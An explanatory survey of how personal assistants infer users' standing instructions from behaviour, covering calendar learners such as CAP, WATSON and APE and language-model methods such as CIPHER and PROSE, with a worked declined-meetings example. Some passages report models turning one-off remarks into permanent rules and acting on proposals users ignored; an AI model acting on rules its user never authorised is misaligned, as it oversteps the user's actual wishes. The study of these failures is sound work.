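# Assistants that infer a user's standing instructions from behaviour: how rules are learned, revised and mistaken

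## What an inferred standing instruction is

A software assistant that works for one person over months handles the same situations repeatedly, such as a weekly invitation or a supplier's invoice. The person can deal with each one as it comes or give the assistant a standing instruction, which applies to every future occasion of a stated kind. "File supplier invoices under accounts" is an example. Many assistants now run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. Some of these assistants keep notes about their users between sessions, so they can store standing instructions in plain words.

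An inferred standing instruction is a rule that an assistant forms by observing the user, who has not stated it. For example, an assistant may notice that the user always files certain invoices in the same folder, and start doing so unasked. This is useful because few people could list their own rules, and fewer would try. But the assistant has only the behaviour to go on, and the same behaviour can come from a settled wish or from a circumstance that will be gone next month. An assistant that infers a wrong rule will repeat the mistake until somebody notices, whereas a wrong guess about a single request leads to only one bad answer.

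### Condition and action

In *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions*, Moghe, Xia and colleagues (2023) define standing instructions as "user-provided natural language statements to change or prescribe system behaviour under certain circumstances". The circumstances are the rule's condition, and the prescribed behaviour is its action. To build their dataset, NLSI, they wrote if-then templates and had a language model reword them into sentences such as "If I'm looking for a flight, American Airlines is my go-to". One rule can also trigger another. For example, a second instruction in the same profile specifies economy class whenever the airline is American Airlines.

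NLSI holds over 2,400 English dialogues in 17 domains. Each comes with a user profile of about ten instructions, about two of which apply to the request, and the correct commands to a booking or search service. A model has to pick out the instructions that apply and turn them into commands. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 tests, got the whole command right in 46% of cases at best, and in 58.5% when given the applicable instructions. Cases where the user's request contradicts a standing instruction were harder. The request should take precedence, and the best method handled 35% of these cases correctly, compared with 71% of plain cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are dated, but a model still has to decide whether an instruction's condition holds and then carry out the action.

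NLSI treats every instruction in a profile as the user's own, so the question of whether a rule is right doesn't arise. Moghe and colleagues note that a real system might infer preferences from continuing interaction, and that preferences learned this way usually take a form the user can't read or edit. A user can read and edit an inferred rule if it is written in plain words, but no one has confirmed that the rule is right.

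A standing instruction has at least a condition and an action. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for coding assistants that turns users' corrections into rules and also records their exceptions and scope. Scope can mean the situations in which the assistant applies a rule or those in which it should, and much of the trouble with inferred rules comes from differences between the two. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether a rule is worth having. The study gave simulated users 284 standing rules that they never volunteer, and kept only rules that run against the default, meaning that a helpful assistant without the rule would plausibly do something else. For example, if a user avoids crowded or loud events, an assistant that doesn't know this will accept an invitation to one.

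### The declined meetings

In this example, all the figures are invented. The working week has 45 one-hour slots, Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 18:00. Over five weeks, a user receives 20 invitations and declines 5, all for the sales team's weekly call on Thursday at 16:00. None of the 15 accepted invitations came from sales, fell on a Thursday or started at 16:00 or later. The user declines the call because they have to collect a child from school on Thursdays in term time. The assistant has only the sender, day, hour and answer for each invitation, not the user's reason.

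### Requests, facts, predictions and habits

"Decline this one" applies to a single invitation, whereas a standing instruction would also cover later ones. Wording often marks the difference. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for household robots, is designed to store "always cook 2 eggs from now on" and discard "no salt this time". But wording alone is a poor guide. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) built a test in which a model must choose whether to keep a piece of information permanently, use it once, check it against an outside source or ask the user about it. They deliberately used words like "always" and "today" in a few places where the usual reading is wrong. A fixed keyword rule chose correctly on 26% of the 70 test items, worse than giving the most common answer every time (31%).

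The same paper also uses 36 items drawn from real conversations with a chatbot. Independent annotators judged that 21 of them applied to one occasion only and 7 were suitable to keep. The sample is small and heavily screened, but it suggests that most requests to an assistant are not standing instructions. Models, however, tend to treat them as if they were. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users interrupted a minor coding chore with remarks such as "you don't need to keep asking me", which could mean "during this chore" or "ever again". Of the notes that five models wrote afterwards, between 69% and 94%, depending on the model, stated a rule for future sessions.

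A standing instruction differs from a fact about the user in how the assistant uses it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that carry information across sessions, distinguishes facts, which an assistant reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as instructions. "The user has a child at school" is a fact that may bear on many decisions, but it dictates none of them, and other evidence can outweigh it. "Decline Thursday at 16:00 in term time" is an instruction that determines the answer whenever its condition holds.

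For some purposes, a user's preferences need to be distinguished from their instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, point out that an assistant can be right that a user dislikes sales pitches and still lack permission to turn them away.

Predictions are harder to keep apart from instructions, because both are inferred from the same record. An assistant that predicts the user will refuse the sales call next Thursday will be right all through term, but that prediction is about what the user will do, not what the assistant should do. Designers disagree about how far repeated behaviour justifies inferring an instruction. One prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tells the model to assume that a value the user frequently chose is the user's preference. The prompt in *Deep Personalization*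 (2026), written for a desktop assistant, forbids treating a recurring application, domain or task as a preference. In *PersonalAlign* (2026), annotators class an intent as a routine only if it has appeared many times in nearly identical form, and the assistant may infer a routine from time and scenario without further detail. The more cautious designs seem right for anything with consequences, because frequency is direct evidence for a prediction but supports an instruction only on the further assumption that the user had real alternatives and would choose the same way if asked.

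Some habits fail that last condition. A person may reliably leave a difficult colleague's messages until the evening, and an assistant that held those messages until 18:00 would fit the record perfectly. But if asked, the person might well say they have been trying to stop. The assistant would have predicted the habit accurately, but the person never wanted it treated as a standing instruction, and more observation would not reveal the mistake.

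### Five stages

Ding and colleagues divide the life of stored information into ten operations, from observing to rolling back, but five stages are enough for an inferred rule.

1. Observe. The assistant records what the user did and in what circumstances, here twenty invitations with sender, day, hour and answer.
2. Form candidates. It looks for rules that fit. "Decline calls from sales" fits all twenty invitations, and so does "decline everything on Thursdays". Each is a candidate rule, one that fits the observations but that the assistant has not yet adopted.
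3. Adopt. It settles on a candidate and holds it as a standing instruction from then on, with or without asking the user.
4. Apply. A new invitation arrives, and the assistant decides whether the condition holds and, if so, carries out the action.
5. Revise. The user overrides a refusal, or the school term ends, and the assistant narrows the rule, replaces it or drops it.

Older assistants carried out these stages by applying statistical learning to logs of behaviour, while current ones often write themselves notes. The user may have a say when a rule is adopted, when it is revised, or not at all. Research covers the stages unevenly. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, which they do not claim is a complete census. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 87 deal with validation, the check between storing something and trusting it, and 27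 with undoing the effects of something stored in error.

### What the assistant can observe

Nearly anything a user does in front of an assistant can serve as evidence. Jeon and colleagues gave this idea a general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options. If r(c) is how much the person values the outcome of option c, the probability of choosing it is

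P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was open. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks what they value: at zero they choose at random, and as β grows they nearly always take the best option. The scheme covers demonstrations, corrections and even the off switch. Someone who leaves a robot running has chosen "not off", so doing nothing is evidence too. Researchers still build on the scheme, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

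To infer a user's wishes from behaviour, the assistant needs to know the user's options and β. With a real user it has to guess both, which makes even a plain action ambiguous. The refusals on Thursday at 16:00 may reflect the caller, the day or the hour. They may also reflect a calendar program with no easy way to propose another time, which the user might have preferred to refusing.

Edits and corrections look more informative because they show what the user put in place of the assistant's work, but they don't always mean that something was wrong. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an assistant builds a login system by one method and the user asks for another. The annotation guide labels this neutral because the user had never specified a method and is only now stating a preference. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme that sorts negative feedback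 into four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining the remedy, and asking for missing information. Feedback that explains the remedy gives the assistant the action for a future rule, but it may well leave out the condition, which is whether the remedy applies to this file, this project or everything. For that reason, *TellOnce* does not turn feedback into an active rule if its meaning or scope is unresolved.

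A user's approval can mislead an assistant when the assistant mistakes courtesy for satisfaction, or when the user cannot see whether the job was done. Both happened in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trained small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In several conditions, the judge was a separate model that read the reactions of simulated users. An early version of this model took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise, with over 90% confidence. In a customer-service test, it interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it passed on were failures for which they had thanked the assistant, because they could not see whether it had done the job. The trained models changed their internal weights and did not write rules, so the 80% does not transfer to a calendar assistant.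 But a user who approves a summary without opening the original also cannot tell whether the summary is accurate.

Silence is the weakest of these signals. Chen and colleagues tested it with pairs of matched histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches from now on. The user accepts in one history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the proposal and ask if the user ignored it. Across four lightweight models and six ways of supplying the history, no combination handled both cases correctly in more than 23% of pairs. One combination acted on ignored proposals 26% of the time, and 53% when the researchers also showed it the text of the proposals. Silence can still carry information, as leaving an off switch alone does, but only if the user saw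 the proposal and could easily have objected.

### Two errors

A rule can fit every observation and still be wrong, in one of two ways. One is overfitting, which means adopting a rule that matches accidents of the observed cases and fails on new ones. In the constructed example, "decline whatever sales sends" matches all twenty invitations, but only because in those five weeks the sales team happened to send nothing else and nobody else happened to want that hour. An assistant following this rule would wrongly decline a sales meeting on Tuesday at 11:00 and fail to decline a finance meeting on Thursday at 16:00.

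Overgeneralisation means applying a rule outside the situations that supported it, usually because a limiting condition has been lost. For example, "Decline Thursday at 16:00" is right every week until the holidays begin. *MemFail* (2026) illustrates faulty storage with a smaller case, in which a system stores a user's liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food.

Liang and colleagues define this error formally by comparing three sets of situations: those that the past interaction warrants, those that the assistant's note covers, and those in which the assistant acts on the note. The assistant overgeneralised in writing if the note covers more than the interaction warrants, and in reading if it acts on the note in situations the note does not cover. Suppose that acting without a check is right in one context and harmful in all others. An assistant that follows its note exactly does no harm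 as long as the note names that context. If the note omits the context, the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of occasions that fall outside it, even though the remembered action is still correct where it was learned.

The two errors are also discovered in different ways. New invitations will expose an overfitted rule fairly soon, as other teams book the Thursday slot and the sales team books other days. A rule that is missing "in term time" will pass any test that uses only invitations from the same term, however many there are. "Decline sales calls, all year round" contains both errors, and fixing one leaves the other in place.

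## How earlier assistants learned rules from logged behaviour

From the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, researchers built assistants that logged one person's actions and ran a learning algorithm over the log. Few people would build an assistant this way today, but these methods show clearly how behaviour becomes a rule, because each uses a fixed procedure that a reader can follow by hand. Of the four systems described here, three managed calendars and one, APE, monitored programmers at work.

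### Decision trees turned into rules

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed CAP, the Calendar Apprentice. From June 1991 a secretary there used it to manage a faculty member's meetings. For each new meeting, CAP suggested default values for the location, duration, start time and day of the week, which the secretary could keep or overwrite. CAP logged the final choices, so ordinary use of the calendar produced the examples it learned from.

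Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, describes each of these records as a list of a meeting's features and their values, such as the type of event, the attendees' positions and departments, and whether they belonged to the user's own group. One record is for a meeting with a single member of the computer science faculty, outside lunchtime, and includes the room. CAP used 11 to 16 features, depending on what it was predicting.

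A decision tree is a sequence of tests on such features. CAP grew its trees with an algorithm called ID3, which starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the feature that best separates the outcomes. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. With two possible outcomes, one of which makes up a share p of the group, the entropy is

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all the outcomes agree and 1 when they are evenly split. ID3 chooses the feature that lowers the average entropy most, divides the examples by it and repeats the step within each new group.

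In the declined-meetings example, 5 of the 20 answers are refusals, so the entropy H is about 0.81. Dividing the invitations by sender separates all five refusals from the fifteen acceptances, which reduces H to 0 and completes the tree after one test. Dividing by day or by hour works equally well, so the choice between the three may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the columns in the log.

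Each path through a finished tree is an if-then rule. The tests along the path form the condition, and the most common outcome at the end of it is the action. CAP relearned its rules every night:

1. It built new trees from the most recent 180 meetings.
2. It pruned the trees into a list of rules. Pruning removes a test from a path when the rule predicts about as well without it. If a path read "from sales, on a Thursday" and every sales invitation had come on a Thursday, the day would add nothing and could go.
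3. It merged the new rules into a database of older ones, updated the record of how well each had predicted, and sorted the rules by that record.

Most of the rules were short. In the group's early tests on two features of meetings, the learned rules did about as well as rules written by hand. CAP later gathered about five user-years of experience and learned several thousand rules. Blum reports CAP's accuracy for two users, based on 1,685 meetings from two years of Mitchell's calendar and 554 from a second person's.

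| CAP's prediction | Mitchell | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 33% |
| Duration | 63% | 69% |
| Day of the week | 50% | 37% |
| Start time | 34% | 32% |
| Average | 53% | 43% |

These scores are useful for suggesting a default value, since the secretary can correct a wrong guess with a moment's typing. They would be too low for a standing instruction that the assistant carried out unasked, because about half of its actions would be wrong. Some of the errors came from CAP's method rather than from unpredictable users, since Blum's own algorithms did better on the same records.

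Much of the difficulty came from changes in the user's schedule between semesters. A seminar could move to another day, or the user could begin teaching a large class, and rules learned in the autumn would then fail in the spring. When Blum ran one of his algorithms through Mitchell's meetings in order, the larger drops in its accuracy at predicting location came roughly at semester boundaries. To limit this problem, CAP learned from only the latest 180 meetings, a number its designers chose by trial and error. If Mitchell's meetings were spread evenly over the two years, 180 of them would cover about eleven weeks, so for the first five or six weeks of a new semester, most of the examples would still come from the old one. With a shorter window, CAP would have adapted faster but had fewer examples for each rule.

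An assistant that learns from a window of this kind adapts to change by dropping older data. In the declined-meetings example, it would gradually lose the rule about Thursdays during a long holiday and relearn it the next term, without ever adding the condition "in term time". CAP kept its older rules, so a rule that had once worked could return. But a rule could not include the semester as a condition unless some logged feature marked it.

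### Memory-based prediction

At the MIT Media Laboratory, Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes built a calendar agent that stored individual cases and formed no rules from them. Their 1992 paper, *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, describes an agent that predicted whether its user would accept an invitation, decline it, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. The agent stored each situation with the user's answer. It described a situation by 32 features, chosen by its designers, that covered the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week.

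When a new invitation arrived, the agent compared it with every stored one and let the most similar cases vote:

1. It gave each feature a weight, according to how well the new invitation's value for that feature had gone with one particular answer in the past. If the user had refused everything from sales, a new invitation from sales would give the sender a large weight.
2. It worked out how far apart two values of a feature were by checking how often they had led to the same answer. Monday and Friday count as close if the user treats them alike.
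3. It multiplied each of these distances by the feature's weight and added them up, which gave the distance between the new invitation and the stored one.
4. It took the five closest cases. Each voted for the answer the user had given then, and its vote counted as one divided by its distance, so a case twice as far away counted half as much. The answer with the highest total became the prediction.

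In the declined-meetings example, suppose for simplicity that the features have equal weight, and that two values are 0 apart if they always led to the same answer and 1 apart if they always led to opposite answers. Sales then invites the user to a meeting on Tuesday at 11:00, when the user has accepted other meetings. This invitation differs from the earlier refusals in day and hour, a distance of 2, and from the acceptances only in sender, a distance of 1. The five closest cases are all acceptances, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. A finance meeting on Thursday at 16:00 is at a distance of 1 from the refusals and 2 from the acceptances, so the agent predicts a refusal.

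Both predictions are right, but partly by luck. The log describes a meeting's time by two features and its source by only one, so the time gets more votes. If the log had also recorded the organiser's name and the meeting's title, three features would have pointed to the sales team and two to the Thursday slot, and both predictions would have been wrong. The designers' choice of features therefore builds in a hidden assumption about the user's reasons.

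In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok argue that their assistant has an advantage over CAP because it doesn't use rules. An assistant loses detail when it condenses its cases into rules, while theirs could still use all of it. It could also explain a suggestion by showing similar occasions when the user had done the same thing, which users could understand without learning a special notation. But each explanation covers only one prediction. A user who learns that an invitation resembles three they refused earlier can judge the resemblance, but can't tell which future invitations the agent will also treat as similar. The condition that a rule would state exists only as weights and distances, which change as cases accumulate.

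After a wrong prediction, the agent also asked the user whether it had given too much or too little importance to the topic, the initiator or another participant, and adjusted its ratings slightly. Maes and Kozierok built a mail agent on the same design, which users could also teach with invented examples. The user would create a message with every field blank except the sender and drag it into a folder. Blank fields matched anything, so this single example worked as an explicit rule for all mail from that person. Maes and Kozierok had not decided how much weight to give invented examples relative to observed ones.

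The published tests used simulated people. Kozierok and Maes made up a professor, her director and six students, gave each regular commitments and preferred meeting times, and worked out how each would answer a series of invitations. They left each agent's first five predictions out of the results because these were essentially random. Over the next few dozen invitations, errors became much rarer and the agents' confidence in their correct predictions rose. One agent did well despite its user's unusual preferences, because that user disliked fixed weekly meetings and so received many similar separate requests. These results show that the method can recover preferences someone has written down and applied consistently. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to learn the preferences of real users, who are less consistent, and they had begun a trial in their own office.

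The agent recalculated its weights only at intervals, for example overnight. To keep up with changing habits, it deleted its oldest case whenever its memory was full, which has much the same effect as CAP's window. Kozierok and Maes also planned to let users tell the agent that part of their recent behaviour would soon be out of date. They reasoned that the times that suit a person at a university change often, while more general preferences tend to last.

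### Association rules

Association rules come from the analysis of shop purchases, where they typically show that people who buy one product often buy another. Each record is a set of items, and a rule X → Y means that records containing X tend to contain Y. The rule's support is the share of all records that contain both X and Y, and its confidence is the share of records containing X that also contain Y. In *Using Association Rules to Learn Users’ Assistance Requirements*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) applied the method to a calendar assistant.

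For the rule "from sales → decline" in the declined-meetings example, 5 of the 20 invitations came from sales and met with a refusal, so

support = 5/20 = 25%.

All 5 of the invitations from sales met with a refusal, so

confidence = 5/5 = 100%.

The usual algorithm, Apriori, takes a minimum for each number and returns every rule that meets both. It first finds single items that are common enough and then combines them, since a combination can never be more common than its parts. Here a decision tree would use only one test, but Apriori returns seven rules that predict a refusal, because sender, day and hour each predict it perfectly, and so does every combination of them.

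Schiaffino and Amandi used minimums of 20% for support and 80% for confidence. If the user now accepts a sales meeting on a Tuesday, the confidence of "from sales → decline" falls to 5/6, or 83%, and the algorithm keeps the rule. After a second acceptance, confidence falls to 5/7, or 71%, and the algorithm discards it. The minimum for support excludes rules about rare events, however consistently the user follows them. If the user received six invitations a week instead of four, the five refusals would be 5 out of 30, or 17%, and the algorithm would never produce the rule, even though the user had declined every invitation from sales.

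The system that Schiaffino and Amandi built, WATSON, did not predict how users would answer invitations. It learned what kind of help they wanted when, for example, two events overlapped. Some users want only a warning, some want a suggestion, and some want the assistant to solve the problem or to leave it alone. Each record contained the situation, what the assistant had done, how the user had reacted and, where this was clear, whether the help had succeeded. WATSON then worked in four steps:

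1. It ran Apriori on the records and kept only rules that led from a situation and a form of help to a reaction and a result.
2. It removed rules that added little to a simpler one. In one example, a rule about medical appointments has a confidence of 90%, and the same rule restricted to high-priority appointments has 91%. Schiaffino and Amandi discard the narrower rule because the difference is probably chance.
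3. It turned each remaining rule into a hypothesis, such as "when two events overlap and one is a meeting organised by the boss, the user accepts a warning". In their worked example this hypothesis rests on two records out of six.
4. It weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis and adopted those with a certainty of at least 0.5 as facts about the user.

Preferring the simpler rule can leave the assistant with one that is too broad. In the declined-meetings example, "on Thursday at 16:00 → decline" is the closest of the seven rules to the user's reason. But it does no better than "on Thursday → decline", so WATSON's second step would remove it and keep the broader rule, which also declines Thursday morning meetings.

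WATSON calculated certainty as

0.7 × (support of the rule) + 0.15 × (share of evidence in favour) − 0.15 × (share of evidence against),

where each share is measured by the support of the rules that supply the evidence. The rule's confidence doesn't appear in the formula. A hypothesis with nothing against it therefore needs a support of 50% to reach 0.5, so it has to account for half of everything on record. A refusal rule with a support of 25% would reach only 0.325. These settings kept WATSON from adopting rules on thin evidence, but they also made it slow to learn anything specific.

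In a test with 20 users of a calendar system, half had an assistant with WATSON and half had one without it. Over 14 sessions, the assistant with WATSON gave the right kind of help more often, and it improved with time. The groups were small, and the test doesn't show which of the learned facts were true. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) later reported in *Polite Personal Agents* that their strategy for learning how to interact with a user chose the correct form of help more often, on average, than the usual confidence-based method.

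### Repeated sequences of actions

The calendar assistants each predicted one choice at a time, but many office habits are sequences, such as opening a file, copying a figure and pasting it into a report. Programming by demonstration automates such sequences by turning a user's performance of a task into a program. Eager, an early system for the Macintosh program HyperCard, watched for a sequence that the user carried out twice in a row and then offered to continue it. People often do other things between repetitions, and Eager missed those cases.

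APE, the Adaptive Programming Environment, could find repetitions that were far apart. Ruvini and Dony, in *Learning Users’ Habits to Automate Repetitive Tasks*, describe how they built it into a programming environment for the language Smalltalk. It logged actions such as choosing a menu item, entering text or moving a window, and ignored individual keystrokes. From this log it learned habits, each of which pairs a repeated task with the situations in which the user performs it:

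1. A text-searching algorithm finds sequences that occur more than once. One user, for example, always opened the debugger after an error, moved and resized its window, and selected the fifth line of a list.
2. For each repeated task, APE collects the few actions that came just before each occurrence. These are its situations. In normal use, APE looked at three actions.
3. An algorithm called IDHYS takes the first situation as its pattern and compares it with the next. Where the two differ, it puts in a wildcard, which matches anything, and it leaves the rest alone. If the user selected the category MyGraphics and then the class Circle on one occasion, and MyGraphics and then Diamond on another, the pattern becomes "select MyGraphics, then any class".
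4. Situations that came before other actions serve as counterexamples. They limit how far IDHYS may loosen the pattern.
5. A separate decision tree learns whether the user is about to start any repeated task at all. After each action APE consults this tree first, and it looks for a matching habit only if the answer is yes.

Ruvini and Dony added the separate tree because a suggestion at the wrong moment is a nuisance even when the habit behind it is real. In their tests, the tree reduced unwanted suggestions without reducing correct ones. They designed IDHYS because C4.5, the leading decision-tree program of the time, produced patterns that matched too many situations when they used it to choose the task.

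APE could also generalise from only two examples. After a user had saved a backup of the same method for two classes in one category, APE inferred that the user meant to do so for every class in the category and offered to save the rest. Two examples are weak grounds for a rule about a whole category, but APE acted only if the user clicked on the suggestion.

To measure accuracy, Ruvini and Dony took ten logs of 2,000 actions each from students, trained APE on one part of a log and tested it on another. With the settings they chose for practical use, it correctly suggested 63% of the repeated tasks and made an unwanted suggestion after 18% of the other actions. They estimated that a user performs 100 actions in about six minutes, so APE could make up to three unwanted suggestions a minute.

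APE displayed its suggestions in a separate window so as not to interrupt, but about 70% of the fifty students who used it paid attention to the window for about ten minutes and then forgot about it. They complained that they weren't notified when a suggestion appeared, and that a list of actions was hard to read. The rest learned which suggestions to expect and looked at the window when they were about to start a familiar task. All the students were beginners in Smalltalk, so experienced programmers might have reacted differently.

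### How the methods compare

| Method | Examples it worked from | What a user can read | Cases in which the user did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (CAP) | The latest 180 meetings | Short if-then rules | None: the log holds only meetings that someone scheduled |
| Memory-based prediction | Mostly correct after a few dozen invitations, in simulation | Similar past cases, but no rule | Only through suggestions that the user passed over for another action |
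| Association rules (WATSON) | Enough to reach a set share of all records | If-then rules with their support and confidence | Suggestions that the user neglected count as evidence against |
| Repeated sequences (APE) | Two occurrences of a task | A pattern of actions and the task that follows | Every moment at which the user did something else is a counterexample |

The numbers of examples are not directly comparable, because the systems learned different things and only some of the tests involved real users. The tasks APE suggested averaged seven actions, and a sequence that long seldom repeats by accident, so APE could start from two occurrences. A single refusal carries much less information, and two refusals on the same weekday may have nothing else in common.

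The designers disagreed about what makes an assistant understandable. Ruvini and Dony wanted users to be able to inspect and edit what APE had learned, though they didn't regard this as critical. This was one reason they rejected methods that predict from stored cases. Maes and Kozierok held that cases are the more natural explanation and that an abstract rule only adds to the user's mental effort. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A past case helps a user decide whether to accept one suggestion, but a user who wants to correct a standing instruction has to see its condition, which only a written rule shows. The APE students' complaints show that a rule can be open to inspection and still too awkward for most people to read.

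The treatment of inaction matters because a rule needs evidence about when it should not apply. APE had the most of this evidence, since a log of every action also shows every moment when the user could have started a task and didn't. A calendar log contains much less of it. In the declined-meetings example, the fifteen acceptances provide this evidence, and without them "decline everything" would fit the record as well as any other rule. Kozierok and Maes's agent stored a case only when the user did something, so an unanswered invitation would add nothing to its memory.

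## How language models write rules about a user

The calendar assistants could form rules only from features their designers had chosen to log. A language model can read the whole invitation, the user's reply and any remark that came with it, and write a rule as an ordinary sentence, such as "Decline the sales team's Thursday call in term time". It can write this rule without a logged feature for school terms, as long as some of the text mentions them.

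To apply the rule, a program copies the sentence into the model's prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey, describe this kind of assistant by

π(a | s, h, p),

the probability that it takes action a, given the situation s, its own working state h and the user's preferences p. If p is a sentence, anyone who adds, rewords or deletes it can change the assistant's behaviour from the next request on, and π stays as it was. Some assistants store p as a list of numbers instead, which a user can't read.

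CAP's rules applied whenever the logged features matched. A language model applies rules less reliably, because it can fail to connect a sentence in its prompt to the request, or fail to act on it. On NLSI, GPT-4 often failed to apply instructions correctly, even when the prompt contained only the relevant ones.

### CIPHER

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for writing such sentences. It uses the corrections that users of writing assistants already make to drafts before using them. In its framework, PRELUDE, the assistant writes a draft y, the user edits it into y′, and the assistant tries to keep the total amount of editing low over many rounds. The amount of editing in one round, Δ(y, y′), is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete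 or replace to turn y into y′. Gao and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged because retraining a copy for every user would be expensive and could undo the results of earlier safety testing.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, goes through these steps in each round:

1. A new context arrives, such as an article to summarise. A smaller model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
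2. CIPHER compares this vector with those of all earlier contexts. It retrieves the k most similar ones, together with the preference it stored for each. In the tests, k was 1 or 5.
3. If k is more than 1, the language model merges the retrieved preferences into one short phrase, f. In the first round there is nothing to retrieve, so f is empty.
4. The language model writes the draft y, with both the context and f in its prompt.
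5. The user edits the draft into y′ or leaves it as it is.
6. CIPHER calculates Δ(y, y′) and compares it with a fixed tolerance, δ.
7. If the edit is within the tolerance, CIPHER stores f as the preference for this context. If the edit exceeds it, the language model reads both versions and writes a new phrase to explain the change, which CIPHER stores instead.

The tolerance stops CIPHER from discarding a phrase that has just worked. Without it, when a draft satisfied the user, the model would have to infer a preference from the lack of edits. It would conclude that the user had none, and CIPHER would store that conclusion in place of the phrase. The drawback is that CIPHER always treats an unedited draft as approval.

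Each stored pair is an inferred rule. The action is a phrase, such as "bullet points, brief", but the condition is a vector, and the rule applies to contexts that lie near it. A user can therefore read and edit what CIPHER will do but can't tell when it will do it, much as with Kozierok and Maes's agent.

CIPHER also records only one explanation for each edit. In the declined-meetings example, if the assistant drafted an acceptance of the Thursday call and the user changed it to a refusal, the model could explain the edit as a dislike of sales calls or as a wish to keep Thursday afternoons free. Apriori would have listed both rules with their figures, but CIPHER stores whichever explanation the model produces.

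### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The documents came from five sources and the notes from four, in equal numbers and mixed order. Each source was paired with one fixed preference. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief, with bullet points and parallel structure, and summaries of film reviews had to be written as questions and answers. The assistant was not told which source a text came from.

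GPT-4 played the user. It first judged whether each draft met the preference, then rewrote only those that did not. Without the first step, it edited every draft, even those that already met the preference. The table gives the total number of tokens edited, averaged over three runs. Each method that retrieved earlier cases retrieved five.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
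| One preference for all contexts, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. A variant that used a different model for the vectors did even better on emails, at 8,391. The method that applied one preference to all contexts did worse on summaries than no learning, probably because it committed the assistant to a style that was wrong for most of the documents. When a user's wishes depend on the situation, a rule without a condition can lead to more editing than no rule.

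To measure accuracy, Gao and colleagues checked whether the phrase CIPHER used was closer to the true preference for that source than to the preference for any other. It was in 48% of rounds for summaries, where chance would give 20%, and in 47% for emails, where chance would give 25%. The email results are hard to interpret because only 25% of the contexts retrieved for emails came from the right source, which is no better than chance, compared with 76% for summaries. Phrases taken from random sources shouldn't fit the right one in 47% of cases, or save so much editing.

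Most of CIPHER's failures on summaries came from the step in which the model explains an edit. The model often noticed one aspect of a preference and missed others, such as short sentences or a second-person narrator. Merging the retrieved phrases lost further detail. If some mentioned a "second-person narrative" and others only a "narrative", the merged phrase often left out the second person. The prompts encouraged this loss of detail because they instructed the model to give the user's "generic preference" and the phrase that best represented the retrieved ones.

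The test is also easier than real use because the simulated user had a written preference behind every edit and kept to it for all 200 rounds, so no edit was a whim or depended on a passing circumstance. Kozierok and Maes's tests with a simulated professor have the same limit. Two small checks with people supported the simulated results. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. Three people edited summaries by hand and changed about twice as much in CIPHER's as in those written with the true preference. In both checks, however, the researchers told people which preference to apply.

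### Better descriptions and real users

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found several faults in this test. Four of the five preferences for summaries included "short", "brief" or "concise", and some, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. Drafts written under the same preference could also need very different amounts of editing, so the amount of editing was only weakly related to how well the assistant had understood the user.

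The PROSE method learns a user's preferences from texts that the user wrote unaided. The model writes its own version of a text, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and scores each against the user's other relevant texts. Scores run from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for clear support, and the model drops preferences that score too low.

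A new test, again with a simulated user, measured how far each method closed the gap between knowing nothing about the user and knowing the true preference. CIPHER, adapted to learn from the same texts, closed about 40% of the gap and PROSE about 73%. More than half of the improvement came from better prompts, since a version of CIPHER with PROSE's wording reached about 61%. Checking each point against other texts added less than two percentage points. This step removed phrases that fitted only one text, such as "include personal details about characters", but the model had mostly ignored those where they were irrelevant. A spurious preference about which meetings to decline would be more serious than one about style, which often does no harm.

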